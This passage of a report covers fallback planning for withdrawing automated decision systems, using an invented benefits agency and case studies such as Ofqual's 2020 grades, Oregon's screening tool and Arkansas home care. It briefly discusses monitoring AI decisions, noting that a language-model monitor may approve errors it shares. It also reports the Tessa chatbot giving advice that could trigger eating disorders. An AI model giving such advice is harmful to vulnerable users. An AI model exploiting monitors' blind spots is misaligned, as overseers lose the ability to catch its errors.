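The monitor only has to check that the simple controller could still bring the machine back to safety after a command, so the switch happens before anything goes wrong. It doesn't have to judge whether the command was the best one available.

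The agency has candidates for most of these parts. The AI system is the complex controller, caseworkers or a checklist can serve as the simple one, and the trigger table contains the switching rules. Caseworkers were wrong in 8% of the sampled files, so they are a weaker backup than a proven controller, but the agency can measure their error rate.

The monitor doesn't carry over to claims decisions, because no instrument can measure whether a refusal is wrong in the way that a sensor measures the angle of a pole. A correct refusal and a wrong one both produce a letter, a reason and a closed case. They differ in whether the claimant qualifies, which the system was supposed to determine. A program that could reliably recognise wrong refusals would be a better decision system than the one it was monitoring, and the agency should use it to decide the claims. If the monitor is another language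 model, it may also approve errors that it would have made itself.

An appeal may also reveal a wrong refusal only months later, when the claimant has already lost her home and no fallback can restore her earlier situation.

The agency can still build partial monitors for problems that software can recognise without deciding the claim. These include a missing document, a language the system does not support, and a wage that differs from the tax record. The monthly blind sample also detects a bad system, but only after hundreds of people have received wrong decisions.

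The idea of a recoverable state is more useful. The agency can let the system make only decisions that can be undone without much harm, mostly grants, and have a person make every refusal. This rule doesn't depend on detecting errors, because software only has to check whether the proposed answer is a refusal. It doesn't stop wrong grants, but it keeps the system from causing the harm that the agency is least able to repair.

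### England's exam grades in 2020

England's exam regulator, Ofqual, replaced a disputed grading system with human judgement in four days and published unusually detailed data on the results. The system was a statistical model, not AI, intended to grade students after the government cancelled the 2020 exams because of the pandemic. These included A levels, which decide most university places.

Teachers submitted the grade each student would most likely have achieved and ranked the students in each subject. Ofqual's *Awarding GCSE, AS, A level, advanced extension awards and extended project qualifications* (2020) describes how the model then predicted the spread of grades at each school from the school's past results in the subject, adjusted for changes in students' earlier attainment. The ranking helped determine which students' grades changed. For small groups, the model gave more weight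 to the teachers' grades, because no statistical model can reliably predict results for so few students.

Ofqual had judged that the teachers' grades would make national results "implausibly high". The share of A levels with the top grade, A*, would have risen from 7.7% to 13.9% in one year. Almost all the teachers Ofqual interviewed said they had generally predicted how students would do on a good day.

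The model had its own weaknesses. In tests on 2019 data, it came within one grade of the right result for more than 90% of students in 51 of 55 A-level subjects. That is a loose standard, because a student can lose a university place over a single grade.

Students received the calculated grades on 13 August. According to Ofqual's *Summer 2020 results analysis* (2020), the model had lowered 39.1% of the teachers' A-level grades, left 58.7% unchanged and raised 2.2%. The share of students affected was higher because most take several subjects. Ofqual's figures imply that about 184,000 of 275,000 students, or 67%, had at least one grade lowered.

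On 17 August, Ofqual announced that every student would receive the higher of the teacher's grade and the calculated grade. In *Statement from Roger Taylor, Chair, Ofqual*, Taylor (2020) apologised for causing students anguish, damaging public confidence and burdening teachers with appeals, but he did not claim that the teachers' grades were more accurate.

The results rose sharply. Ofqual's *A level results 2020* (2020) shows that 25.2% of grades were A or above in 2019, compared with 27.6% of the calculated grades and 37.7% of the teachers' grades. The final share was 38.1%, according to the school leaders' union NAHT. The share at grade C or above rose from 75.5% to 87.5%.

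The effect on university places was smaller than one might expect from these figures. UCAS (2020), the UK's admissions service, found that about 100,000 of the 160,000 students in England with higher A-level grades already had a place at their first choice. Of the other 60,000, about 15,000 now met their first choice's conditions. UCAS's *Students supported to return to preferred choices* (2020) reported on 11 September that 87% of such students across the UK had a place at their first choice, their reserve choice or a comparable university, and fewer than 10% had no place.

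Universities had to find room for them. Between the switch and the end of the admissions cycle, the number of 18-year-olds with places grew by 5.5%, compared with 1.6% in the same period of 2019, according to UCAS's *What happened to the COVID cohort?*. Acceptances at universities with higher entry requirements grew by 7.5%. The government helped by lifting its limits on student numbers, including those for medicine. Even so, about 1,000 more students than expected put off their start. The new route might have caused far more disruption if universities could not have expanded.

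Ofqual could fall back on teachers' grades quickly because it had collected them in June. This put little burden on students, who didn't have to appeal. Ofqual let students keep a calculated grade if it was higher, so nobody lost a grade they had already received. This rule raised few grades, since 97.8% of final A-level grades were the same as the teacher's. It could have a larger effect at an agency that copied it. If two independent processes each wrongly grant 4% of ineligible claims, giving every claimant the better of the two answers would wrongly grant almost 8% of them.

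The fallback did less well on independence and accuracy. The model had also relied on teachers, through their rankings, so a student whose teacher underrated her could have lost out under both processes. The teachers' grades were known to be generous, and Ofqual had no time to make schools apply the same standard. The share of final grades at A or above rose by 17.1 percentage points from 2019 at independent schools and by 9.7 points at sixth form colleges. Ofqual notes that independent schools usually have more students near the top grades, which accounts for some of the difference. Nobody can say which process graded individual students more accurately, because the exams never took place.

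### Oregon's child-welfare screening tool

Oregon took a slower and more limited approach when it replaced a tool that helped hotline workers decide which reports of child abuse to investigate. The state's Department of Human Services introduced the tool in December 2018, initially with 11 workers, according to its *Safety at Screening Research Brief*. The tool scored the likelihood that a child would later enter foster care or become the subject of an investigation. Workers made the decision themselves and could use the score as they saw fit.

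Oregon had based its procedure on a tool in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. In April 2022, the Associated Press reported Carnegie Mellon University research which found that, given comparable rates of calls, the Allegheny tool would have recommended investigating two-thirds of Black children, compared with about half of all other children. Oregon's tool may not have had the same fault, because the department had added a statistical correction for bias.

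The following month, the department told staff that it would stop using the algorithm. Willamette Week's *Oregon Department of Human Services to End Its Use* (2022) reported that a less automated model called Structured Decision Making would replace it on 30 June. Workers using such structured tools answer set questions about a family, and the answers guide their response.

The department's spokesman, Jake Sunderland, told Willamette Week that neither media coverage nor biased results had led to the decision. He said the department had chosen in 2021 to replace its screening process, and that the new tool was incompatible with the algorithm. The new tool used information about the particular family, while the algorithm's score came from aggregate child-welfare data. Senator Ron Wyden, who had asked the department about racial bias, said the department was "pausing" the algorithm, according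 to New Hampshire Public Radio (2022), but this was a withdrawal because the department planned to replace the algorithm completely.

The switch was relatively easy because hotline workers had always had the authority to decide. PBS's *Oregon dropping AI tool used to help decide child abuse cases* reported that many other child-welfare agencies also used the new model. Oregon could therefore learn from their experience.

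The replacement's independence and accuracy are less certain. Both tools start with a call to the hotline, so if people are quicker to report Black families, the replacement will begin with the same skewed set of cases. Sunderland said the department wanted to improve equity, accuracy and consistency, but he gave Willamette Week no error rate for either tool. An error rate would be hard to measure, because if a worker decides not to investigate a report, the department may never learn whether the child was in danger.

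### A fallback specification for the agency

The specification below covers the invented agency's current restriction and a full suspension. It assumes a trial has shown that a published checklist can safely grant 7,000 of the 10,000 claims that arrive each week. The AI system grants 8,500 of those claims.

| Item | Specification |
|---|---|
| Start | The agency switches routes within the deadlines in its trigger table. |
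| Route during a restriction | Caseworkers decide every proposed refusal, every claim with foreign-language documents and 500 proposed grants a week, without seeing the system's answer. The system grants the rest. |
| Route during a suspension | The checklist grants claims that meet all its conditions. Caseworkers decide the other 3,000 a week. The checklist never refuses a claim. |
| Legal authority | Before launch, the agency's lawyers confirm in writing that it may use the checklist and make provisional payments. |
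| Permitted evidence | Staff and the checklist use original documents, tax records and the claimant's own statements. They do not use the AI's answers, scores, summaries or extracted figures. |
| Independence | The agency tests each route on the 30 sampled files that the system got wrong and records how many errors it repeats. For disputed cases, a caseworker also telephones the claimant, and a second caseworker checks any refusal. |
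| Accuracy | Of the roughly 350 sampled files that the checklist would grant, no more than 9 may be wrong. This keeps the upper end of the 95% interval below 5%. Reviewers also check 200 checklist grants a week. |
| Speed | Caseworkers decide within 10 working days, or within 2 if the claimant may lose her home or cannot buy food. |
| Provisional payment | Existing payments continue until a caseworker decides. New claimants receive provisional payments if they have no decision after 10 working days. The agency recovers the money only if the claimant gave false information. |
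| Consistency | All routes apply the same law. If a caseworker and the system disagree about a new claim, the caseworker's decision stands. |
| Burden | Claimants do not reapply or send documents again. The decision letter gives reasons and a telephone number for a person who can change the decision. |
| Capacity | During a suspension, caseworkers need 1,500 hours a week for claims and 100 for checks, out of 1,800. |

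The most important figure is the 7,000 claims the checklist could grant each week. If it could grant only 5,000, caseworkers would have to decide the other 5,000. After the weekly checks, they would have time for at most 3,400, so the queue would grow by at least 1,600 claims a week and more people would come to depend on provisional payments.

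## Whether people can take the work back

The fallback specification is based on sixty caseworkers each deciding two claims an hour. This is possible only if the agency still employs enough caseworkers and they still know how to do the work.

### How fast the backlog grows

If the agency suspended the system and had no checklist to grant the simple claims, its caseworkers could decide 3,600 of the 10,000 claims that arrive each week, and the backlog would grow by 6,400 a week.

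If caseworkers take claims in order of arrival, the wait in weeks for a new claim is the backlog divided by 3,600, or about 1.8 weeks after the first week and 3.6 weeks after the second. The agency would pass the break-even wait of 2.1 weeks (a backlog of 7,560 claims) early in the second week. From then on, the faulty system would be cheaper overall. If the agency had suspended the system for applying an unlawful rule, it couldn't switch it back on just because it was cheaper, so it would need more capacity.

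People would also still be waiting after the suspension ended. After a two-week suspension, the backlog would be 12,800 people. If the system then returned and decided every new claim, the caseworkers would need 3.6 weeks to clear the backlog. If they also had to decide the 1,500 claims that the system proposes to refuse each week, they would need about six weeks.

Working harder would not close a gap this large. To keep up with 10,000 claims a week, the agency would need 167 caseworkers, or its 60 caseworkers would have to decide each claim in less than 11 minutes. If holidays and illness kept 12 of them away, the rest could decide only 2,880 claims a week.

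People can take the work back much more easily if they decide only the proposed refusals. That takes 25 caseworkers, and nobody has to wait longer for a grant.

This arrangement assumes that the system's grants are sound. The 2.4% error rate for grants in the agency's sample has an interval of about 1.3% to 4.3%, or between 110 and 360 wrong grants a week. With the other 35 caseworkers, the agency has time to check the 500 proposed grants it mixes in with the refusals each week. After four weeks, it will have checked 2,000. If it picks them at random and 2.4% are again wrong, the interval will shrink to about 1.8% to 3.2%.

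If the AI system were fully suspended and the checklist handled the easy claims, caseworkers would have 1,700 hours a week for the remaining 3,000 claims, or 34 minutes each. Those claims would probably be harder than average. If they took 40 minutes each, caseworkers would finish only 2,550 a week and the queue would grow by 450 a week.

### Do skilled people lose their skill?

Deskilling is the loss of the ability to do a task after a machine has done it for some time. If it slowed the agency's caseworkers to 45 minutes per claim, they could decide 2,400 claims a week instead of 3,600. If it also raised their error rate from 4% to just over 5%, they would cost more per claim than the system even with no wait, which would remove the comparative case for switching to them.

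The best-known evidence comes from medicine. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology*, 2025) studied 19 doctors at four Polish centres, each of whom had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. In late 2021 the centres introduced an AI tool that marks possible polyps on the doctor's screen. Because the centres were taking part in a trial, the tool switched on automatically on some days and off on others.

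The researchers compared examinations done without AI in the three months before the tool arrived with examinations done without AI in the three months after. They measured the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer. The rate fell from 28.4% (226 of 795) to 22.4% (145 of 648). The 95% interval for the drop was 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points.

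There are good reasons to doubt that AI caused all of this. The researchers did not randomly assign doctors to work with or without AI, so anything else that changed that winter could have contributed. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, and the centres filled the free places with patients from their waiting lists. They did 1,382 examinations in the second period, including those with AI, compared with 795 in the first. Busier doctors may have looked less carefully, and Budzyń and colleagues had no data on how long each doctor spent looking.

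The patients in the second period were also slightly younger, which would tend to lower the detection rate, but more of them were men, which would tend to raise it. The drop remained after the researchers adjusted for age and sex. They could not fully adjust for the reason for referral, because they did not know it for 37% of the patients.

Chance may have played a part too. The two centres with the highest initial detection rates had the largest falls, as one would expect if those rates had been unusually high for a few months and then returned to normal. In Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI at Queen Mary University of London, also warned against concluding that AI alone was responsible.

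Even if AI did cause the drop, the doctors may not have lost any skill. Three months is a short time to forget something they had practised for decades. The researchers suggest that doctors who get used to AI become less motivated and less focused without it. Their attention might return within days of switching a tool off, much sooner than they could rebuild lost knowledge.

A Norwegian trial published in June 2026 fits the idea that the effect is temporary. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before they had an AI tool, while they used it and after the researchers took it away. It measured the share of colonoscopies that found a polyp of at least 5 mm. For the six experienced doctors, that share was 28.3% before, 26.7% with AI and 27.2% afterwards.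 For the seven less experienced doctors, it rose from 31.9% to 39.5% with AI, then fell to 36.3%. Neither group's rate after the removal differed significantly from its starting rate.

The Norwegian study does not directly replicate the Polish one, because the Polish doctors used AI on some days and not on others, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it altogether. The Norwegian doctors' situation is closer to that of an agency that withdraws its system.

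The trial doesn't rule out a moderate loss of skill. For the experienced doctors, the results are compatible with a fall from 28% to roughly 23%. Three of the less experienced doctors performed 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase. They were also still gaining experience during their roughly two years in the trial, which could have hidden some deskilling. Pedersen and colleagues see the same problem in a three-year study by Okumura and colleagues, in which detection rates without AI did not decline.

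There is still little research on the subject. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of how AI affects clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of deskilling in only one study, the Polish one.

Colonoscopy is also an imperfect comparison for claims work, because a doctor with an AI tool still steers the instrument, watches the screen and decides what to remove. When a system decides claims from start to finish, caseworkers may not see an ordinary claim for years.

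### The accounting firm that forgot

The closest parallel to a benefits office is an accounting firm in Northern Europe with nearly 1,000 employees. *The Vicious Circles of Skill Erosion* (Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues, 2023) describes what happened when the firm gave up a program that had managed its clients' fixed assets, such as buildings and machinery, for seven years. The program appears to have been rule-based software, not modern AI. It calculated each asset's yearly loss of value, kept the accounts consistent with the tax records and filled in the tax report. The firm had no complaint about its accuracy. Managers dropped it in 2015 because they wanted all accounting in one system. The new system had no special functions for fixed assets.

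The accountants then had to do the work in spreadsheets and found that they couldn't. They no longer knew how to calculate and report some of the figures, although they were legally responsible for them. When a director asked one accountant where the numbers in a tax report came from, the accountant said they came from the old program's report.

The worst gap was a step the accountants didn't know existed. The old program had automatically allocated the differences between depreciation in the accounts and depreciation for tax. After the switch, nobody did this. The firm found out months later, when clients and the tax agency asked why the balance sheets didn't match. *Consequences of Discontinuing Knowledge Work Automation* (Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues, 2018), an earlier paper on the same firm, reports that the accountants had been asked what the new system should include but couldn't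 name functions they had never noticed. One accountant recalled that the people choosing the features had left out a "luxury feature" that turned out to be the allocation.

The firm had taken some precautions. It had appointed one accountant as the program's key user, who attended outside training and passed the knowledge on. The program could explain its calculations, and its supplier ran courses. But the accountants rarely opened the explanations, and one of them recalled not paying attention in training because the software would handle any change in the law. The key user was unhappy with the decision to drop the program and left soon afterwards.

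Rinta-Kahila and colleagues explain this as a vicious circle. A reliable program gives staff little reason to check its work or keep up with the rules. As their skills fade, the task becomes harder and they depend on the program more. Managers see good results and have no reason to insist on practice, and nobody notices the lost skills until the program is gone.

Some of the staff had never had the skill. One accountant, for example, had not managed fixed assets before the firm bought the program. An agency that has used AI for five years may have many caseworkers who have never done the work without it, and a refresher course will not be enough for them.

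Recovery was slow. The firm paid consultants from the old program's supplier to trace the missing figures and correct the tax reports. The accountants studied tax rules, solved example cases together in workshops, attended compulsory outside courses and wrote their own manuals. They opened old client records in the discontinued program and worked backwards from its results to learn its method. By mid-2017, about two years after the decision to replace the program, their skills were clearly improving. If the invented agency decided 3,600 claims a week for two years, more than 660,000 people would be left waiting.

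Working backwards from old results was reasonable at the firm because the program had been right. An agency that withdraws a system because it decided claims wrongly can't train its staff that way, since they would learn the system's mistakes along with its method. It needs training cases whose answers experienced people have checked independently.

The evidence comes from a single company, and only three of the people interviewed for the 2018 paper had used both systems. The researchers relied on what staff told them and did not test anyone's skill before or after. Still, the missing allocations are hard to dismiss, because clients and the tax agency found the errors themselves.

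*AI Debris* (Frimpong, 2026) calls expertise that an organisation has lost to an AI system "capability debris" and argues that removing the system doesn't restore that expertise. The paper makes a conceptual argument and cites the accounting firm as support, so it adds little independent evidence.

### Cutting the staff too early

Organisations can also lose the capacity to take work back by cutting staff. In 2025 Commonwealth Bank of Australia announced that it would cut 45 customer-service jobs after introducing a voice bot to answer calls. The Finance Sector Union challenged the cuts, saying that calls were increasing and that the bank was offering staff overtime to handle them. In August the bank reversed the decision and acknowledged that it had been wrong to treat the jobs as redundant.

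The bot answered calls but did not decide claims, and the dispute was about workload, not wrong decisions. The bank could change course fairly easily because it acted within weeks, while the people who knew the work were still available. A year later, many of them would probably have found other jobs.

An agency can avoid this mistake by keeping its caseworkers until the system has been through at least one full year of blind samples, including the busiest season. When it calculates the savings from cutting their jobs, it should also subtract the cost of a fallback that works without them.

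### What keeps a fallback usable

An organisation can't preserve every skill that a machine replaces, and it shouldn't try. In iTnews' *AI and skillsets*, Rinta-Kahila says that people have to accept their reliance on technology and ask which skills to retain. His example is airline pilots, who may have to fly when the automation can't. For the agency, the skills worth keeping are weighing evidence, applying exceptions and explaining a refusal, but it matters little if caseworkers forget how to type payslip figures into a form.

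The table compares five remedies. The costs are for the invented agency, at $40 an hour, the rate implied by its $20 per claim.

| Remedy | Example | Cost in staff time | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retained manual cases | Caseworkers decide 500 random claims a week without the system | 13,000 hours a year, or $520,000 | Indirect and mixed |
| Timed drills | All sixty caseworkers work without the system for one day each quarter | 1,440 hours a year, or about $58,000 | No direct test of whether they preserve skill; they do measure speed and readiness |
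| Parallel running | Caseworkers and the system both decide 1,000 claims a week for four weeks | 2,000 hours, or $80,000, each time | Gives a direct comparison of accuracy, but only for that period |
| Reserve staff | 27 trained people from other offices practise for two days each quarter | About 1,300 hours a year, or $52,000, plus $32,400 for each week they are called in | No direct test; the accounting firm's experience suggests that one expert is too few |
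| Written procedures | Staff write a manual with worked examples and update it when the law changes | 200 hours to write, or $8,000, and perhaps 100 hours a year to update | The accounting firm's staff used manuals to recover, but had ignored written explanations before |

None of the Polish, Norwegian or accounting studies compared an organisation that used one of these remedies with a similar one that did not. Budzyń and colleagues call for randomised crossover trials, in which the same doctors would work with and without AI in random order. Until someone runs comparable trials in offices, organisations will have to choose a remedy based on indirect evidence and what each one costs.

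Retained manual cases are the most expensive remedy on the list but also the most effective. Each caseworker would decide about eight ordinary claims a week, which gives new staff a way to learn the work and experienced staff a reason to follow changes in the law. The claims must be chosen at random, because caseworkers who see only the claims that the system can't handle may become very good at unusual cases and slow at ordinary ones. The decisions can also be used to regularly measure the caseworkers' own error rate.

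Regular manual work may not be enough, though. After the AI tool arrived, the Polish doctors still performed 47% of the examinations in the study without it, yet their detection rate in those examinations fell. If AI caused that fall, alternating between working with and without a tool doesn't fully protect people from its effects. The agency could give caseworkers whole days or weeks without the system instead of having them alternate within a day, but nobody has shown that this works better.

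Drills take far less time, only four days a year. That is probably too little practice to maintain a difficult skill, but it is enough to discover that a password has expired or that nobody can issue a letter by hand. A drill should use real claims and run at full speed. If staff know the date months ahead and managers choose the easiest files, the drill won't reliably test whether the agency can take the work back.

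Parallel running makes most sense before an agency launches a system, after a major update and before a suspended system returns. It costs as much per claim as manual work, and someone must also settle disagreements between the caseworker and the system. It also has a weakness as training. The caseworker's answer doesn't take effect, so staff may treat it less seriously than a decision that a claimant will read.

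The 27 reserve staff would cover the shortfall if the checklist could grant only 5,000 claims a week. Deciding all 10,000 claims without a checklist would require 107 more permanent caseworkers and cost about $6.7 million a year. A reserve is much cheaper, but its members need current training, access to the files and managers who will release them at short notice. The offices that lend them will also have their own work to do that week.

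If the agency could afford only part of this, it should start with the manual and the quarterly drills, then have staff keep deciding as many cases by hand as its budget allows. The manual alone would be a poor use of money. Staff at the accounting firm always had access to the explanations but had no reason to read them until the program was gone.

### Signs that a fallback exists only on paper

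Managers can't easily see whether staff have lost a skill, and the staff may not know either. Rinta-Kahila and colleagues suggest looking instead at whether people know what steps the system performs, keep up with the rules and check its results. The table lists measures, based on these signs and the problems described above, that the agency could check every quarter. The thresholds are examples.

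| Measure | Warning sign |
|---|---|
| Recent practice | More than a fifth of the caseworkers in the plan have not decided a claim without the system in the past three months |
| Speed | Claims that the checklist would leave to caseworkers take more than 34 minutes on average in a drill |
| Accuracy | The lower end of the 95% interval for errors in a drill is above the 5% tolerance |
| Understanding | Asked where a figure in a file came from, staff can only name the system |
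| Access | Staff cannot open the original documents, issue a decision letter or authorise a payment while the system is off |
| Dependence on one person | The drill fails when the most experienced caseworker is absent |
| Written procedures | A new caseworker cannot decide a test claim with the manual alone |
| Spare hours | The plan uses hours that staff already spend on appeals or telephone calls |

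The last measure is easy to overlook. A suspension will make many claimants call the agency. If 1,000 people call in a week and each call takes ten minutes, the calls will take up 167 of the 200 hours that the suspension plan has to spare.

Suppose the agency runs its first drill and finds that eight of the 60 caseworkers in its plan have left or are away. Another 12 have never decided a claim without the system and need constant help. The remaining 40 take 40 minutes per claim, so they could decide 1,800 claims a week. That is half the number in the plan, and a full suspension would send them 3,000. They could still decide the 1,500 proposed refusals, which would take 1,000 of their 1,200 hours. Until it trains more people, the agency has enough staff to restrict the system but not to suspend it without building up a backlog.

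## Who decides on withdrawal, and why it often comes late

Clear criteria and trained caseworkers are of little use if nobody has the authority to stop the system, or if the only person with that authority is reluctant to use it. At the invented agency, seven parties might hold that authority.

| Who | What they know | How fast they can act | Interest in keeping the system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caseworker on shift | Odd decisions in individual files, but not the overall error rate | Minutes | Little, unless managers judge her by the length of the queue |
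| Owner of the service | Error rates, costs and the backlog | Hours | Strong, because she answers for the backlog and may have chosen the system |
| Independent risk team | Results of the blind samples, but less about daily work | About a day | Weak, if its budget doesn't depend on the service |
| Board | Summaries that other people write | Days or weeks | Mixed, because it wants the savings but fears a scandal |
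| Regulator | Complaints, reports and what its inspectors find | Usually months | Little, though it may hesitate to interrupt a public service |
| Court | Evidence that the parties bring on a legal question | Days for a temporary order, often years for a final ruling | None |
| Supplier | Faults that several customers report and changes to the model, but rarely whether a claimant qualified | Minutes | Strong, because it earns money from use, unless it fears legal trouble |

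The people who first notice a fault often can't do much about it. The Veterans Benefits Administration, for example, closed its own analyst's report on the incomplete evidence lists within a month. The owner of a service can do more, but to stop the system she has to put its failure in writing and explain the backlog to her superiors. She may also honestly believe that one more repair will fix it. Courts and regulators don't have this conflict of interest, but they depend on others to bring them evidence.

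### Many can suspend, few can restore

One way to avoid late withdrawal is to let many people pause the system but only a few restart it. At the agency, any caseworker could pause the system for one type of claim, and two caseworkers together could pause it completely. Only the head of the risk team or her deputy could restart it, and neither should have built, bought or run the system. The board would decide on permanent withdrawal, which affects budgets and jobs and is rarely as urgent as a pause.

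Sixty caseworkers could raise a lot of false alarms, so the cost of each one matters. Suppose two of them see several strange decisions in a morning and pause the whole system until the next day. The agency holds the 2,000 claims that arrive that day, apart from urgent ones, which caseworkers decide by hand. If nothing turns out to be wrong, the system decides the rest the next morning. At the earlier figure of $10 for each week a claimant waits, the false alarm costs at most $4,000.

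If the alarm is real, the agency saves much more by pausing. A fault that raises the error rate from 6% to 16% causes 200 extra errors a day, which cost $400,000 at $2,000 each. Pausing is therefore worthwhile if more than about 1% of alarms reveal a fault of this size. For a fault that raises the error rate only to 7%, the threshold is about 9% of alarms.

These results depend on the pause being short. If a false alarm stopped the system for two weeks and the agency held every claim, 20,000 people would wait a week on average, at a cost of $200,000. The agency should require the head of risk to decide within one working day whether to restore the system, and should start its fallback if she needs longer. If she misses the deadline, the system should stay off until she decides. Otherwise, a faulty system could return simply because she was ill.

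The calculation also leaves out how managers react to frequent alarms. With one false alarm a week, they would soon stop taking alarms seriously and might start asking caseworkers to keep their doubts to themselves. The agency should record what each caseworker saw and tell her what the check found, so that she learns which signs matter. It shouldn't penalise anyone for a false alarm raised in good faith.

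It is also debatable whether someone who didn't build the system should decide on its return, since the builders usually understand the fault best. They should explain the repair and provide the test results, but they have an interest in believing the repair worked. The head of risk may keep the system off too long, because people will blame her for restoring a bad system but not for a long queue. She should have to record the harm caused by the delay alongside her reasons for keeping the system off.

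### Forty campaigns to end an algorithm

When nobody inside an organisation stops a system, people outside may campaign to stop it. Johnson and colleagues studied 40 such campaigns. They gathered cases from research and reading lists they knew, three public databases of AI incidents, academics and an advocacy group, then searched the web for cases from missing countries. They chose cases that covered different fields and had enough public documents for a timeline, and stopped adding cases when new ones no longer produced new themes. The systems include chatbots, facial recognition, grading models and benefit formulas, so many are not AI in the modern sense.

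Organisations had abandoned 24 of the 40 systems by the time of the study. This 60% rate can't be generalised to all harmful systems, or even to all criticised ones, because the study included only systems that someone had called to end or that the owner had already dropped. It left out systems that harmed people without attracting attention and those that an organisation quietly replaced. It also counted a system as abandoned if one user gave it up. PredPol, a program that predicts where crimes will happen, counts as abandoned even though some of the dozens of US police departments that used it kept it.

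The study divides the campaigns into six phases, which can overlap, repeat or be missing. In the discovery phase, people learn that a system exists or that it causes harm. In diagnosis, they gather evidence by testing the system or requesting public records. Dissemination brings the problem to a wider audience, often through the press. Dialogue is the exchange between critics and the system's owner. The decision is whether to repair the system, leave it alone or abandon it. The last phase, which the study calls death, covers the move to another process and attempts by those affected to get redress.

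Seven factors seemed to influence whether an organisation abandoned a system and how long it took.

| Factor | Abandonment tends to be easier when | Abandonment tends to be harder when |
|---|---|---|
| Users or subjects | People use the system themselves | An organisation uses it on people who may not know about it |
| Stated purpose | The owner says openly what the system is for, so critics can contest it | The purpose is hard to find out |
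| Dependencies | The system stands alone | Other processes rely on it |
| Public notice | The owner announces the system before using it | The public finds out months or years later |
| Access | Outsiders can test the system | Only staff can run it |
| Visibility of criticism | The press or social media pick up the story | The owner deals with complaints in private |
| Regulation | Lawmakers ban a specific use | Lawyers have to argue from older laws in court |

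Most of these factors made it easier to withdraw Tessa, a chatbot that the US National Eating Disorders Association had offered since February 2022. In May 2023 an activist posted screenshots of Tessa giving advice that could trigger an eating disorder, and an official of the association accused her of lying. The post went viral, and two days later the association announced that it would shut Tessa down. The invented agency's system would be much harder to remove because it makes decisions about claimants, outsiders can't test it, and the agency needs it to pay people on time. Johnson and colleagues recommend that owners plan and budget for a backup to reduce this dependence.

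Owners chose to end most of the abandoned systems. When a court or an enforcement agency forced the decision, it often took years. In Idaho, lawyers for people who received home care spent 2,000 hours and more than $40,000 on experts before they reached a settlement. But the comparison doesn't show that legal action delays withdrawal, since people are more likely to sue when an owner refuses to give up a system.

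The factors are patterns the researchers saw in public documents, which can show the order of events but often not the motives. For example, the study presents Oregon's child-welfare tool as a case where press coverage helped lead to withdrawal, because the department dropped the tool soon after an Associated Press story. The department's spokesman denied any connection.

### Home care in Arkansas

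The Arkansas case shows that an organisation can lose in court and still keep a system for months. The system was a formula called Resource Utilization Groups (RUGs), not modern AI. It set the hours of home care for people on ARChoices, a Medicaid-funded programme for people disabled enough to qualify for a nursing home. Medicaid is the US public health cover for people on low incomes.

Before 2016, a nurse from the state's Department of Human Services asked each person a long list of questions and decided how many hours of care they needed. *Challenging the Use of Algorithm-driven Decision-making in Benefits Determinations* (2020) reports that Bradley Ledgerwood, who has cerebral palsy and needs help to eat and dress, received 56 hours a week from his parents. From January 2016, nurses still asked the questions, but the formula sorted people into 23 groups, each with a fixed number of hours.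 Legal Aid of Arkansas' *ARChoices*, a guide for people fighting the cuts, says the department admitted in court documents that it had lost the data behind those numbers, which would mean nobody could check whether they were right.

Almost half of the people on the programme lost hours, according to a later federal appeals ruling, *Elder v. Gillespie* (8th Cir. 2022). The first legal victory came within a year, in November 2016, when a federal judge held that the department's letters were inadequate and ordered it to explain in plain terms why it was reducing someone's care. The ruling applied to the letters, so the department could keep using the formula.

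Ledgerwood and others also sued in a state court, saying the formula had cut their hours by 43% on average. The court temporarily barred the department from reducing their care. The state's Supreme Court upheld this order in November 2017 and agreed that the cuts would cause irreparable harm (*Arkansas Department of Human Services v. Ledgerwood*, 2017, Justia).

On 14 May 2018, more than two years after the first cuts, Judge Wendell Griffen stopped the department from using the formula for anyone because it had not given the public adequate notice before adopting the rules. He did not rule that the formula calculated people's needs wrongly, so the department could bring it back by following the proper procedure. Within days, the department tried to bring the formula back through an emergency rule. Griffen suspended that rule and held the department in contempt of court.

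The department now had no method that everyone accepted. Legal Aid, which represented the plaintiffs, said that nurses could go back to making the decisions. But the federal agency that oversees Medicaid told the state in June that it had approved no alternative to the formula and would not approve professional discretion. The state would have found this hard to ignore, because the federal government paid about 70% of the programme's costs. Legal Aid's lawyer, Kevin De Liban, replied that federal rules didn't require an algorithm and that the state's question had been "very short and slanted". According to the Arkansas Democrat-Gazette's *DHS told to apply disabled care tool*, 870 applications were already waiting and 1,360 people were due for their annual assessment.

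The department then held five public hearings and adopted a permanent rule. On 8 October Griffen lifted his ban, which had lasted just under five months, and the department started using the formula again. By then almost 2,400 applications were waiting and more than 2,800 assessments were overdue, as the Arkansas Democrat-Gazette's *Justices overturn contempt of court order* reported. The formula was finally replaced in January 2019, after state lawmakers had approved a different method.

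In April 2019 the state's Supreme Court overturned the contempt finding by five votes to two. The department had argued that Griffen's order created an emergency because it left no way to assess people, and the majority held that the emergency rule complied with his order. The two dissenting judges pointed out that the department had not shown that it had asked the federal agency about other methods before declaring the emergency. If the department had obtained approval for a second method in 2016, it would have had another way to assess people, and so neither grounds nor need to claim an emergency.

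The new method, the Arkansas Independent Assessment, was also an algorithm. Nurses from a private company, Optum, questioned people at home, and software sorted them into tiers based on their answers. *Medicaid Home-Based Care*, an account from campaigners on the plaintiffs' side, says the new system found 30% of the people on the programme ineligible for any care. The court record confirms some of the harm. Three people who had each received 30 to 33 hours of care a week lost some or all of it. Under the rules, their care should have continued while they appealed, but they went without services for two to three months. The department conceded this and called it a mistake.

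They sued state officials, and the Eighth Circuit let the case proceed in December 2022. In August 2023 the state settled for $460,000, with $120,000 for each plaintiff and $100,000 for Legal Aid (Albarado, 2023, *Disabled Arkansans obtain settlement, program improvements in lawsuit against DHS officials*). Johnson and colleagues describe this money as compensation for the cuts under RUGs, but the suit was about the system that replaced RUGs. They also count RUGs as abandoned, which is true of the formula but may make the outcome for people on the programme sound better than it was.

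Other states are having the same dispute. In May 2026 the National Health Law Program and other groups sued Nebraska over a new assessment system that, they say, uses an algorithm to cut home care.

### When the supplier controls the switch

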